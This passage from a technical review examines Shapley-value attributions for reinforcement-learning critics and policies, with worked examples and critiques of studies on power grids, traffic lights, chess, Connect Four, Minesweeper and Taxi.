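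The losses for behaviour are much lower, at about 0.004 for the masked network and 0.001 to 0.002 for the attribution network. But these games have 81 possible actions, most with a probability near zero in any state, so even a masked network that always returned zero would have a loss of no more than 0.012.

The problem is also easier than the number of states suggests. The networks train on states the agent encounters, and if the agent never acts at random, the hidden code determines the whole run. With 81 codes and at most six guesses, such an agent sees no more than 406 different states out of 280 billion. Random exploration would add to this number, but the networks still don't need to learn about most of the state space.

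### Explaining from old data

If the agent can't collect new runs, FastSVERL can use weighted records from earlier in training. Ideally, each recorded state would have a weight equal to how often the current policy visits it divided by how often it occurs in the records. These frequencies are unknown, so Beechey and Şimşek substitute a ratio of action probabilities,

$$\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

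where π is the current policy and π_t is the policy that chose the recorded action.

This substitution is flawed because the weights, on average, leave the mix of states unchanged. Suppose the old policy went left or right equally often in some state and the current one always goes right. Records of going right get a weight of 2 and records of going left get 0, so the average weight is 1. The average is 1 in every state, as long as the old policy sometimes took each action that the current one takes. But how often an agent reaches a state depends on its earlier actions, and the weights account only for the action it takes once there.

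The weights nevertheless helped in the 8-feature Mastermind game, where the error was lower than with unweighted old data, though higher than with new data. A possible explanation comes from a test in a small gridworld, where the plain weights did worse than no weights, and weights rescaled to add up to 1 within each training batch did best. Where the old and current policies disagree, most records get a weight near zero and a few get a very large one. Rescaling limits the influence of the large weights, so the weighting probably favours states where the policies agree.

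The clipping tests fit this explanation. Beechey and Şimşek tested three clipping ranges for the weights, with nearly identical upper limits (1.990 to 1.998) but lower limits that differed fivefold (0.002 to 0.010). Accuracy got worse as the lower limit rose. If this explanation is right, the method should work less well when a new policy acts like the old one in states the new policy no longer visits.

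### Keeping up with a learning agent

An agent's policy and critic change throughout training, so the correct attributions change too. Sampling methods would have to start again after each change, whereas FastSVERL's networks can continue training from their current weights. Beechey and Şimşek trained these networks alongside an agent in the 8-feature game and varied the number of explanation updates per agent update.

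The error in the value attributions rose sharply at ratios of 1:1 and 2:1 when the agent's performance suddenly improved, but stayed relatively low at 10:1 and 50:1. The error started low in all four versions only because an untrained critic's estimates hardly depend on the features and an untrained attribution network returns values near zero.

Keeping the explanations up to date in this small game therefore took at least ten times as many updates as the agent needed. At low ratios, the explanations were least reliable when the agent was changing fastest, which is probably when a developer would most want to look at them.

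### Training without the masked network

Beechey and Şimşek also propose a version without the masked network. Wherever the attribution network's loss includes a coalition's worth, they randomly pick one recorded state that matches the current one on the known features and use the critic's estimate for that state. A single estimate can be far off, but the estimates are correct on average. With squared error, the noise only adds a constant to the expected loss, so the best attributions stay the same.

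For behaviour explanations in the 8-feature game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact worths. It saved little time for outcome explanations, because most of that time goes to learning the less informed agent's returns.

The single-sample version depends on finding matches, so with continuous features it fails in the same way as averaging over recorded states, by giving every feature the same attribution.

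*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) applies the same principle more broadly and trains networks on noisy estimates of the attributions themselves. The noise averages out only if the estimates are unbiased, and according to the paper, one popular estimator, SGD-Shapley, is noticeably biased.

More recent work extends trained explainers to other kinds of data. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) trains one that works on grids of different resolutions. *GRAIL* (2026) explains models of time series such as heart recordings. It reports that, without an input indicating position, its network learned to output only the average of its targets. In the prediction game, every feature's average attribution is zero, so a FastSVERL network that failed in this way would return zeros. The efficiency correction would then give every feature an equal share, and the attributions would still add up to the correct total.

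### Three sources of error

An attribution can be wrong because of too few samples, an inaccurate masked network or an inaccurate critic. In the key-and-door example, suppose the masked network outputs 6 instead of 5 when only the door is known, and the critic predicts 10 with both features when the true return is 8.

| Calculation | At the door | Holds a key |
|---|---|---|
| one joining order (door first), masked network | 3.5 | 4 |
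| both orders, masked network | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| both orders, exact averages of the critic's estimates | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| both orders, exact averages of the true values | 3 | 3 |

Sampling more orders moves the result from the first row to the second, but no further. One can estimate the sampling error by repeating the calculation with new random orders and measuring how much the results vary. This variation doesn't include the masked network's error, which is the same in every repeat. When a coalition is small and its features are discrete, many recorded states match it exactly, so one can average the critic's estimates over those states and compare the average with the masked network's output. Large coalitions are harder to check because few states match them.

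The difference between the last two rows comes from the critic. This difference is an error only if the attributions are meant to describe the agent's actual expected return.

FastSVERL's attribution network adds its own error, and repeating the calculation doesn't reveal it because the network outputs the same attributions for a given state every time. A practical check is to run permutation sampling on a few states, using the same masked network, and compare the two sets of attributions.

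## What has been found in control tasks and board games?

Researchers who apply Shapley values to trained agents have mostly explained policies. Beechey and colleagues list eleven such studies from 2019 to 2022, and only three explain a value function. Two concern emergencies in power grids, and the third concerns traffic lights.

### Power grids and traffic lights

In *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a simulator to control a power grid in an emergency. They explained the agent with DeepSHAP, the shortcut for neural networks described in the previous section, using a sample of states for comparison. The results are therefore approximate interventional attributions of a value estimate.

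Later reviews describe the study differently. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) presents it as an explanation of the system's actions. *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (2024) more cautiously credits it with initial interpretations, and also argues that grid operators have to find an agent's actions convincing. A value attribution is poorly suited to this because it can show operators which readings made the forecast worse without showing why the agent chose one response over another.

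Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, trained traffic lights with deep Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s,a) for every action and uses these estimates to choose. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the study among those that used DeepSHAP. The agent improved travel time by 21%, waiting time by 28% and speed by 21% compared with lights on a fixed schedule, but these results do not measure the quality of the explanations.

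Schreiber and colleagues write that their approach can explain the agent's policy by showing each feature's impact on each action. A small example shows why this needs care. Suppose a light can turn green for the north–south road, with a queue of n cars, or for the east–west road, with a queue of e cars. The two queues are independent and average 5 cars each, and the critic's estimates are

$$Q(\text{north–south}) = -n-2e, \qquad Q(\text{east–west}) = -2n-e$$

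With n = 8 and e = 5, the estimates are −18 for giving north–south the green light and −21 for the other action, so north–south gets it. The long north–south queue has an attribution of −3 for the chosen action and −6 for the other. The difference of +3 is the whole gap between the two estimates, so the queue is the only reason for the choice. The chosen action's attributions alone would wrongly suggest that the queue counted against it. Attributions for every action's Q can therefore explain a choice only after this subtraction.

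### Training an agent on its own attributions

In most studies, the attributions have no effect on the agent. Li and colleagues, whose kernel-based critic appeared in the previous section, feed them back into training. Their algorithm, RSA2C, has an actor that chooses its action by comparing the current state with a set of stored states. The attributions of the critic's value estimate determine how much each feature counts in the comparison:

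$$\kappa(s,s') = \exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-s'_i)^2\Bigr), \qquad w_i=\max(\varphi_i,\varepsilon_0)$$

Here φ_i is a non-negative importance derived from feature i's attributions, and ε₀ is a small minimum weight. If two states differ by 1 in a feature with weight 4, their similarity is 0.14. If the weight is 0.01, their similarity is 0.995, and the actor treats them as almost identical. Li and colleagues don't apply the weights to the value critic, because errors in the attributions could then distort the estimates used to calculate those attributions.

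RSA2C has two versions, which fill in missing features using either a kernel mean embedding or a conditional mean embedding. In the abstract, Li and colleagues call the first version on-manifold and the second off-manifold, but their equations show the reverse, which is correct. A kernel mean embedding represents the missing features' overall distribution, regardless of the known features, so it gives the interventional rule, which is off-manifold. The conditional mean embedding gives the conditional rule, which is on-manifold.

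They tested both versions on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, walking on two legs, and walking on four (Ant). The table shows average returns over ten training runs, first without noise and then with random noise of variance 0.01 added to the state. SAC and PPO are standard neural-network methods.

| Method | Pendulum | Two-legged walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA2C, interventional | −140 / −153 | 279 / 273 | 962 / 955 |
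| RSA2C, conditional | −142 / −155 | 276 / 269 | 971 / 951 |
| RSA2C without attributions | −719 / −785 | 264 / 253 | 954 / 934 |
| RSA2C with uniform attributions | −693 / −762 | 265 / 264 | 957 / 923 |
| earlier kernel actor–critic | −900 / −952 | 225 / 176 | 965 / 959 |
| SAC | −161 / −155 | 314 / 252 | 3,764 / 3,248 |
| PPO | −205 / −272 | 202 / 122 | 677 / −36 |

The attributions made a very large difference on the pendulum, a small one on the two-legged walker and almost none on Ant, where the earlier kernel method did about as well without them. SAC's return on Ant was nearly four times as high as that of the kernel methods. Ant has 105 state features, and Li and colleagues conclude that the kernel representation limits performance on it.

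The evidence on robustness is also mixed. Adding noise only slightly reduced the returns of both versions of RSA2C, and on the two-legged walker they overtook SAC. But the version with uniform attributions lost even less on that task, so the learned weights can't explain the robustness there. With a noise variance of 0.5, RSA2C's returns collapsed, for example to −465 and −704 on Ant.

The attributions added little running time. On the two-legged walker, the interventional version needed about 10% more arithmetic than RSA2C without attributions, and the conditional version needed about four times as much, but the conditional version took only 7% longer per training iteration than the interventional one. On Ant, the interventional version converged in 508 seconds on a CPU, while SAC took 10,288 seconds on a GPU. This comparison overstates RSA2C's advantage, because RSA2C converged to a much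 lower return.

Li and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the attributions identify the features most relevant to improving value. The pendulum result partly supports this, since uniform weights did much worse. But the weights also change how quickly similarity falls with distance overall, so a stricter control would keep the learned weights and assign them to the wrong features.

Value attributions may also be the wrong weights for an actor. In the earlier example of an agent that always follows a sign pointing left or right, the sign's attribution for V is 0, even though the action depends entirely on the sign. With a minimum weight of 0.01 and the two directions coded as 0 and 1, the two states would be 99.5% similar for the actor. To output −1 for left and +1 for right, the actor would need coefficients of about −200 and +200 on the two stored states, compared with about −1.2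 and +1.2 if the sign had a weight of 4.

Something similar may have happened on the pendulum. Early in training, the interventional version ranked the sine of the angle as the least important of the three features, although Li and colleagues note that the sine mainly determines which way to swing. Its rank rose later, and the agent still learned the task.

Li and colleagues find the attributions consistent with the pendulum's physics. In the interventional version, the cosine ranked first throughout. The conditional version emphasised the sine early on and later spread importance more evenly. They attribute the more even spread to better modelling of how the features depend on each other, but the conditional version tends to share credit among dependent features regardless of how the critic uses them. The two versions ended with almost the same return despite their different attributions,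 so a high return doesn't show which attributions are more accurate.

### Exact attributions in two puzzles

The studies so far had no exact attributions to compare with. Beechey and colleagues used the conditional rule to calculate all three kinds of SVERL explanation exactly for two puzzles small enough to sum over every coalition.

In the smallest version of Mastermind studied, the hidden code has two letters, each A or B, and every wrong guess gives a reward of −1. In one game, the code is AB and the agent first guesses AA. The clue shows that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue is useful to the agent and has a large positive attribution for its next guess and for its return. It has a large negative attribution for the value estimate, because the agent now has an even chance of guessing wrong again and its expected return is −0.5. If the clue had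 been 0, only BB would have been left and the expected return would have been 0.

The second puzzle is Minesweeper on a four-by-four board with two mines. In the states Beechey and colleagues examine, one opened square shows the only number that determines where the second mine is. That square has the highest attribution for both the agent's action and its return. The value attributions follow a simpler pattern, positive for opened squares and negative for unopened ones. Beechey and colleagues explain that more opened squares usually mean less uncertainty about the mines. That is probably part of the reason, but an agent that has opened more squares also has fewer risky moves left. Both would raise the value estimate, and the attributions don't separate the two effects.

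### Taking chess pieces off the board

In these puzzles, removing a feature hides information. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) instead removes pieces from the chessboard. The players in the Shapley calculation are all the pieces except the kings, and a coalition's worth is a chess engine's evaluation of the board with only those pieces and both kings. Because the engine is given every altered board in full, an attribution measures the value of having a piece on the board rather than the value of knowing it is there.

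The main engine is Stockfish 17.1. It scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and these scores have no upper limit. Spinnato converts a score c into a probability that White wins:

$$p(c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

A lead of one pawn gives a value of 0.59, five pawns 0.86 and ten pawns 0.98. A board with only the two kings is always a draw, so the baseline is 0.5 and the method needs no comparison states.

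One of Spinnato's examples is a drawn position in which two white rooks balance a black queen. To see how the division works, suppose these are the only pieces besides the kings and the engine rates every position as a certain win, draw or loss.

| Pieces besides the kings | White's winning probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| one or both rooks | 1 |
| the queen, alone or with one rook | 0 |
| both rooks and the queen | 0.5 |

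Averaging over the joining orders gives each rook +1/3 and the queen −2/3. These add up to 0, the difference in value between this position and the baseline.

Some altered boards are illegal. For example, removing a piece that shields Black's king can leave the king in check with White to move, which the rules don't allow. Spinnato then gives the move to the other side. If the board is still illegal, as it is when both kings are in check, it gets a score of 0.5.

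Both repairs can affect the attributions. Whose turn it is can decide a chess game, so changing the turn can alter the score for reasons unrelated to the missing piece. The default score can distort the attributions more. If White has a 0.95 probability of winning and removing one black pawn puts both kings in check, the score falls to the default of 0.5. For that coalition, the pawn appears to help White by 0.45 only because the altered board was illegal. Spinnato intends the repairs to limit bias, but the paper doesn't report how often the examples needed them.

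The engine's score also depends on search. A critic estimates a state's value directly, whereas Stockfish examines many continuations and assumes both sides choose the best moves it can find. The attributions therefore describe the search and the engine's evaluation network together. Spinnato gives the engine 5 seconds for the original position but only 0.1 seconds for each altered one. Suppose the engine finds a winning combination in 5 seconds and scores the original position 0.9, but would have scored it 0.6 after 0.1 seconds. The attributions must add up to 0.4, and 0.3 of this comes from the extra search time.

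In the trapped-rook example, a white rook on b2 contributes 0.56 to White's chances and a black rook on b5 contributes 0.32 to Black's. Spinnato attributes the gap to mobility, since pawns hem in the black rook while the white one is free. This is plausible, but the Shapley value averages over many boards, including some where pawns are missing and the black rook can move more freely, so 0.32 isn't the rook's value while trapped. Removing only the surrounding pawns and comparing the rooks again would test the explanation more directly.

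In one of Spinnato's other examples, a white pawn on f4 has an attribution that favours Black, because it blocks White from giving checkmate on several altered boards. In another, the black queen ranks worst by attribution and a white bishop ranks second best. Spinnato suggests this could help a novice notice that the bishop pins the queen, but a low attribution can have many causes, and the novice would still have to find the pin. Spinnato chose the examples to illustrate chess themes, and the paper includes no study with players.

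Spinnato also compares Stockfish with Leela, an engine based on a neural network, in a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both engines rate White's position as better. Stockfish values the white rook on f6 much more than the black queen on h8, while Leela values them about equally. This difference may reflect what the engines have learned about chess or how far they searched. Repeating the comparison with several time limits would help distinguish these explanations.

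Several limitations appear in the paper itself. A piece's attribution isn't the change in score from removing it from the current position, and it doesn't show which move to play. Many of the altered boards could never arise in a game. The king is never removed, so it has no attribution, even in a position where the best move was a king move. The number of possible altered boards doubles with each piece besides the kings, from 16,384 with 14 such pieces to over a billion with the 30 at the start of a game. Spinnato evaluates at most 10,000 altered boards per position and regards about 14 pieces besides the kings as the practical limit, which takes about five minutes on a laptop.

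### Removing one piece at a time

Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, avoid this growth by removing a single piece from the full position:

$$\text{value of piece } x = E(P) - E(P \text{ without } x)$$

E is Stockfish 17's score at search depth 20. The paper credits this definition to Spinnato, but Spinnato explicitly warns that the difference in score with and without a piece is not its Shapley value. This difference corresponds to only one term in the Shapley formula, the one in which the piece joins last.

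The drawn position with two rooks and a queen shows how Shapley values differ from the values found by removing one piece at a time. Removing the queen raises White's winning probability from 0.5 to 1, and removing either rook lowers it from 0.5 to 0. Single removal therefore gives all three pieces a value of magnitude 0.5, whereas the queen's Shapley value is twice as large in magnitude as a rook's. The signed single-removal values add up to 0.5, but the Shapley values add up to 0 because the position's score equals the baseline.

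A similar effect appears in their data. From 7,656 grandmaster games, they calculated about 12 million piece values and took the median for each type of piece, with a pawn as 1:

| System | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traditional | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| PAWN | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The values for rooks and queens are much too low. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because Stockfish's scores now reflect the probability of winning. A side that is down a knight's worth of material is probably already losing, so further losses change the score less. The rook-and-queen example fits this explanation, because removing either piece already decides the game. Computing Shapley values reduces the problem because it also measures the queen's contribution on boards where other pieces are missing.

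Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores interactions between pieces. They also skip a piece if removing it makes the position illegal. In a position from the 2023 world championship, they couldn't value Black's piece on g6, because without it a white piece on e4 would attack Black's king with White to move. Illegal positions and inconsistent engine results together account for about 1% of the data. They didn't check whether leaving these cases out biases the results, but the omitted pieces are unlikely to be typical, since many of them will be shielding a king.

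The data was mainly for training a network to predict a piece's value without running the engine. The best network, which was given the whole board, was off by an average of 65 centipawns on games not used in training. A network given only the piece's type, colour and square was off by 78. The improvement shows that a piece's value depends on the rest of the position, but an error of two thirds of a pawn is still large for judging a single pawn.

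### Connect Four with hidden colours

Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, hide the colours of some Connect Four pieces from an agent that has learned to play without this information. In Connect Four, two players drop coloured pieces into a seven-column grid and try to get four in a row. The agent always sees which squares are occupied, so it can still tell which moves are legal.

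Wäldchen and colleagues trained agents by self-play with PPO. At each turn they drew a random percentage up to some maximum and hid the colours of that share of the pieces, chosen at random. The agents then played 1,000 games against a search program that simulated 500, 1,000 or 2,000 games. The researchers also checked how many of the 41 moves in a perfectly played game each agent would have chosen.

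| Most colours hidden in training | Win rate, 500 simulations | 1,000 | 2,000 | Correct moves out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | 94% | 91% | 39 |
| half | 79% | 66% | 50% | 39 |
| all | 68% | 47% | 33% | 29 |

The paper generously describes the results as comparable to training with full information. Even the agent trained with up to half the colours hidden won only half its games against the strongest opponent, compared with 91% for the ordinary agent. The method gets the agent used to missing inputs, but the agent being explained is a weaker player than ordinary training produces.

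The network outputs a policy and a value estimate, and either could define the worth of a coalition. Wäldchen and colleagues use only the policy, because the value estimate doesn't choose moves. Their attributions therefore explain behaviour. Using the value estimate wouldn't give SVERL's prediction game, because the agent must also make its later moves with colours hidden, which lowers the return that the network learns to predict.

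For the agent trained with up to half the colours hidden, the explanation uses "partial Shapley values". A piece gets credit only in joining orders where at least half the colours are already known when it joins. Beechey and colleagues object that this leaves out many coalitions, and that a feature's importance may appear only when enough others are missing.

An example with four pieces confirms the objection. Suppose that knowing the colour of any one of three pieces is enough to reveal the right move, and that the fourth piece is irrelevant. Full Shapley values give the three useful pieces 1/3 each. With partial values, a piece joins only after at least two others, and at least one of those is always useful. The new piece therefore adds nothing, so all four pieces get zero, even though the agent wouldn't know the move if it saw no colours. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that partial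 values violate the efficiency axiom.

But in practice, including every coalition made the explanations less accurate. The test used 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move, and the correct explanation was the set of pieces that the move would complete into a line of four. Partial values included at least two correct pieces among the top three in at least 75% of positions. Full Shapley values did worse, even for the agent trained with up to all the colours hidden. That agent's choices were essentially random in many positions when more than half the colours were missing, so the extra coalitions mostly added noise. Sampling error is an unlikely cause, because using about 26,500 joining orders kept it below 0.01 with 99% probability.

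Several faster methods, including DeepSHAP, found the correct pieces much more often than sampled Shapley values did. Wäldchen and colleagues also ran a tournament between methods. Each method selected half of the colours to show the agent, which then picked a move from what it could see. DeepSHAP was among the three best methods over 1,000 games per pairing, but the tournament didn't include sampled Shapley values. The tournament rewards a method for showing information that leads to good moves, even if the agent's original choice wasn't based on that information. One of the other top methods, which searches directly for pieces that preserve the agent's decision, often selected pieces that suggested the right move for a different reason.

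Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that Q-learning might give more sensible outputs when little is known. A policy has no clearly right move on a board without colours, but a value function can still estimate a roughly even chance of winning. This is a good argument for applying the method to value functions, provided the learning targets come from full information. A critic that learns from its own masked estimates can converge to the wrong average, as in the earlier example with the red and blue lights.

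## What may be concluded from an attribution, and how can it be checked?

Very different critics can produce the same attribution for a feature. Suppose a state has two independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the critic's estimate is 10 when they match and 0 when they differ. The average estimate is 5. At (1,1), learning one feature leaves the average at 5, because the other is equally likely to match or differ. Learning the second raises it to 10. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both orders, so each gets 2.5.

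The two features that always match, described in the section on removal, also got 2.5 each under the conditional rule. Two independent features get the same attributions under that rule when the critic adds 5 for each feature equal to 1.

| Critic | Neither known | First known | Second known | Both known | Attributions | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if the features agree | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 and 2.5 | +5 |
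| features always match | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 and 2.5 | −5 |
| 5 for each feature equal to 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0 |

The last column is

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither})$$

which is the joint effect of the two features minus the sum of their separate effects. It is positive when the features need each other and negative when they overlap. The difference matters if, for example, an observer loses sight of the first feature at (1,1). The best estimate then falls from 10 to 5 in the first row and to 7.5 in the third, but stays at 10 in the second.

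The interaction also depends on the removal rule. If the critic uses only the first of the two matching features, the interventional rule gives an interaction of 10 − 10 − 5 + 5 = 0, which indicates no overlap.

### Interaction indices and groups of features

With more than two features, the interaction between i and j can differ from one coalition to another. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all coalitions that contain neither:

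$$I_{ij} = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-2)!}{(|F|-1)!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i,j\}) - v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{j\}) + v(C)\bigr]$$

This equals i's Shapley value when j is always known minus its Shapley value when j is never known.

Averaging can also hide interactions. In the parliament where any two of the three parties have a majority, the interaction index for A and B is zero. Their interaction is +1 when C is absent, because they need each other for a majority, and −1 when C is present, because either of them is enough. The two cases have equal weight, so they cancel. There are also many indices to read, one for each pair of features. The 16 squares of the small Minesweeper board give 120 pairs, and 36 features give 630.

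Another option is to treat several features as one player. Beechey and colleagues suggest doing this with groupShapley, a method from supervised learning, for agents with thousands of features. Dividing the Minesweeper board into four blocks would reduce the number of coalitions from 65,536 to 16. Grouping the cosine and sine of a pendulum's angle would also avoid impossible combinations of the two.

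A group's attribution need not equal the sum of its members' attributions. In the earlier key-and-door example, the two duplicate key features got 3.33 in total under the conditional rule, but they get 3.75 when treated as a single player. Grouping also hides what happens inside the group. In all three rows of the table above, the two features would get 5 as a group.

### Credit for a feature that predicts nothing

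In the agreement example, neither feature alone gives any information about the estimate, yet each gets credit. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses a similar problem with suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity a model predicts but help the model correct another input. Both interventional and conditional SHAP can give suppressor variables nonzero attributions.

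For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to be at distance 0 or 1 from an obstacle, and the return is 0 at distance 0 and 10 at distance 1. Its distance sensor reads 1 too high half the time, regardless of the distance, and a second feature reports this error. The critic computes 10 × (reading − error). When the reading is 1 and the error is 0, the estimate is 10, which is 5 above the baseline. The conditional rule attributes 2.5 to each feature. The interventional rule attributes all 5 to the error and nothing to the reading, because the reading is exactly average and the error is below average.

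These attributions correctly describe the critic, which needs the error to interpret the reading. But a developer who concluded that a low sensor error leads to higher returns would be wrong, because the error is unrelated to the return.

### A hypothesis about Minesweeper

People tend to explain attributions to themselves in ways the numbers may not support. Beechey and colleagues give an example from a small Minesweeper puzzle with about 175,000 possible states. In one state, the opened squares reveal where both mines are. The two unopened squares that contain the mines have negative outcome attributions, which means the agent's return is lower on average when it can see those squares.

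Beechey and colleagues suggested that seeing an unopened square makes the less informed agent more likely to open it, and the agent loses the game if the square contains a mine. To test this, they computed behaviour attributions for the probability of opening each square. An unopened square always contributed positively to the probability of opening that square, which they took as support for their hypothesis.

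In 2025, Beechey and colleagues added that the first set of attributions did not guarantee this result. But the rules of the game did. The agent can only open unopened squares, so the probability of opening square i is zero in every state where i is already open. For any coalition C, let q be the proportion of matching states in which i is unopened. Then

$$p(\text{open } i \mid C) = q \cdot p(\text{open } i \mid C,\ i \text{ unopened})$$

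Since q is at most 1, learning that i is unopened can't lower the probability of opening it, and if q is 1/2, the probability doubles. The attribution therefore can't be negative, whatever the agent has learned, so the test could not have refuted the hypothesis.

A better test would use the size of the effects. Every move in Minesweeper opens a square, so a run never visits the same state twice, and a feature's outcome attribution is the sum of its behaviour attributions weighted by the action values. When the agent knows where both mines are and makes no later mistakes, only the two moves that open a mine reduce the return. The outcome attribution of a mined square is then the penalty for hitting a mine multiplied by the square's total effect on the probability of opening either mine. The hypothesis would fail if the square's effect on the probability of opening the other mine accounted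 for most of the negative attribution.

The previous state of the same game shows why the size of changes in move probabilities matters. Seeing one mined square unopened made the agent more likely to open it, yet the square had no negative outcome attribution. Beechey and colleagues found that seeing the square unopened also raised the probability of the best move, and by much more.

### A convincing explanation of a wrong result

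In Taxi, the state consists of the taxi's x and y coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The 2023 paper reported that in one state, y contributed much more than x to the return. It explained that an agent that knows x but not y might think it has reached the passenger and try to pick them up in the wrong place, incurring an extra penalty of 10.

Beechey and colleagues had accidentally swapped the two coordinates' contributions, although the explanation sounds reasonable. Their 2025 paper gives the corrected result, in which x contributes more than y. They say the original discussion was partly right but considered only some of the feature combinations. It covered what y adds when x is already known, which happens in half of the joining orders, but left out everything x adds and what y adds when it joins before x.

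Checking the efficiency axiom could not have revealed the error, because swapping two attributions leaves their sum unchanged. A test on symmetric features, such as the agreement example, would also have missed it. Testing a critic that uses only x would have exposed it under the interventional rule, because y should then receive no credit.

Writing down a prediction before looking at the attributions would also have helped. Someone who expected y to matter more because of wrong pick-ups could have measured how often the taxi makes them when y is hidden, and compared this with how much worse the taxi does when x is hidden.

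### What the impossibility theorems prove

People often use attributions to guess how a model would respond if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can be no better than random guessing when the attribution method is linear and complete. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference input.

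The theorem has two conditions. First, the comparison data must extend beyond the small region around the current input that the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine different behaviours inside that region with different behaviours outside it. Neural networks easily satisfy the second.

An example with a single feature shows the idea. A vehicle's speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and its current speed is 6. Two critics compute

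$$V_A(x) = x, \qquad V_B(x) = \begin{cases} 2 + 1.5x & \text{if } x \le 4 \\ 12 - x & \text{if } x > 4 \end{cases}$$

Both critics return 6 at the current speed and average 5 over all speeds, so the speed has an attribution of +1 for each. But at a speed of 7, the first critic's estimate rises to 7 and the second's falls to 5. Nobody can tell from the +1 which will happen. For the second critic, the attribution is positive even though increasing the speed to 7 lowers the estimate. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a mismatch is possible in general.

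With several features, one can build such pairs of critics by summing single-feature functions. Under the interventional rule, a feature's attribution is then its function's value minus that function's average, so changing one function does not affect the other features' attributions.

The theorem concerns a test that receives only the attributions and must decide between two hypotheses, for example that the estimate rises or that it falls as the speed increases. The test's sensitivity is how often it detects a rise when there is one, and its specificity is how often it reports no rise when there is none. In the worst case over the possible models, the two add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1, with 0.5 for each.

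### How far the theorems reach

The worst case may be rare. If a critic is known to be linear, a feature's interventional attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, so a user who knows the mean can infer the direction of the feature's effect. A smooth critic may be close enough to linear for this inference to work in many states. Given the theorem, however, users still have to show that the inference holds for their critic, because the attribution alone does not show whether it does.

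The theorem also assumes that the user sees attributions for only one state. At a speed of 7, the speed's attribution is +2 for the first critic and 0 for the second, so comparing two nearby states would reveal the difference. Evaluating the critic at both speeds gives the same answer with less effort. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something similar, since repeatedly evaluating the model can answer a precise question better than many attribution methods that are more complex.

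For SHAP, the formal result covers only the interventional rule. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to the conditional rule but don't prove this. The speed example applies to both rules because it has only one feature, so there are no others to fill in, but it doesn't prove the general theorem.

Perhaps the best defence of Shapley values is that they were never meant to answer this question. The +1 means that the estimate is 1 above average and that speed accounts for the difference, which is correct. This defence is sound, but it doesn't help if people routinely use the number for something else. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025) show that when companies explain lending and hiring decisions by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, the lists can mislead people who want to change the decision. Lei You (2024), in *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values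 for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, also warns that attribution scores may not match the effects of changing features, and proposes a version of Shapley values that accounts for the intended changes.

The same mistake is easy to make with a critic. In the agreement example, each feature has an attribution of 2.5 at (1,1), but changing either one lowers the estimate by 10. In the additive example, the same change lowers it by 5.

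### Comparing with exact values

In a small environment, researchers can calculate the attributions exactly and compare them with an approximation. The comparison can expose programming errors and refute a claim that a sampling method or a trained explainer is accurate. It can't show that the same method works in a larger environment, where Beechey and Şimşek could check only that training converged.

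Shapley values described as "exact" are often exact only in the sum over coalitions. In their 2023 experiments, Beechey and colleagues estimated the occupancy distribution by running the agent, and estimated the returns for the outcome game from simulated runs. Two programs that use different runs can therefore disagree slightly even if both are correct. A comparison works better if both programs are given the same list of states and weights, because any remaining difference must then come from the calculation.

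Some test cases should have known answers. A useful set would contain a critic that ignores one feature, one that adds up independent features with different weights, and one in which features interact strongly. The first two can detect swapped labels, and the third can detect a program that works only when features contribute separately.

### Retraining the critic

Training starts from random weights, so two critics trained on the same data can differ. If a feature has a large attribution for one critic and almost none for another, the large attribution may describe the first critic correctly, but it doesn't show that the task itself makes the feature important.

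Evidence from medicine suggests that such disagreement can be substantial. *Signal or noise?* examined neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. All the networks performed well, but attributions from networks trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. Even for the simple task of recognising a normal heart rhythm, the correlation was 0.57. These networks were classifiers, so the figures don't measure how much critics' attributions vary.

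In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of another, no ranking can include every feature and be both faithful to the model and stable across retrained models. They propose averaging SHAP values over many retrained models.

Attributions averaged over retrained critics, however, describe what the training method tends to produce rather than what a particular critic uses. In the earlier example, a vehicle's warning light is on exactly when its fuel is low. If half the retrained critics use only the light and half use only the fuel level, the average interventional attributions when the tank is low are −1.5 for the light and −1.5 for the fuel level, the same as the conditional attributions. An engineer who needs to know whether the critic in the vehicle relies on the light should look at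 that critic alone.

For a fair comparison, researchers should retrain only the critic and keep the policy and the recorded states fixed, because a new policy alone can change the attributions.

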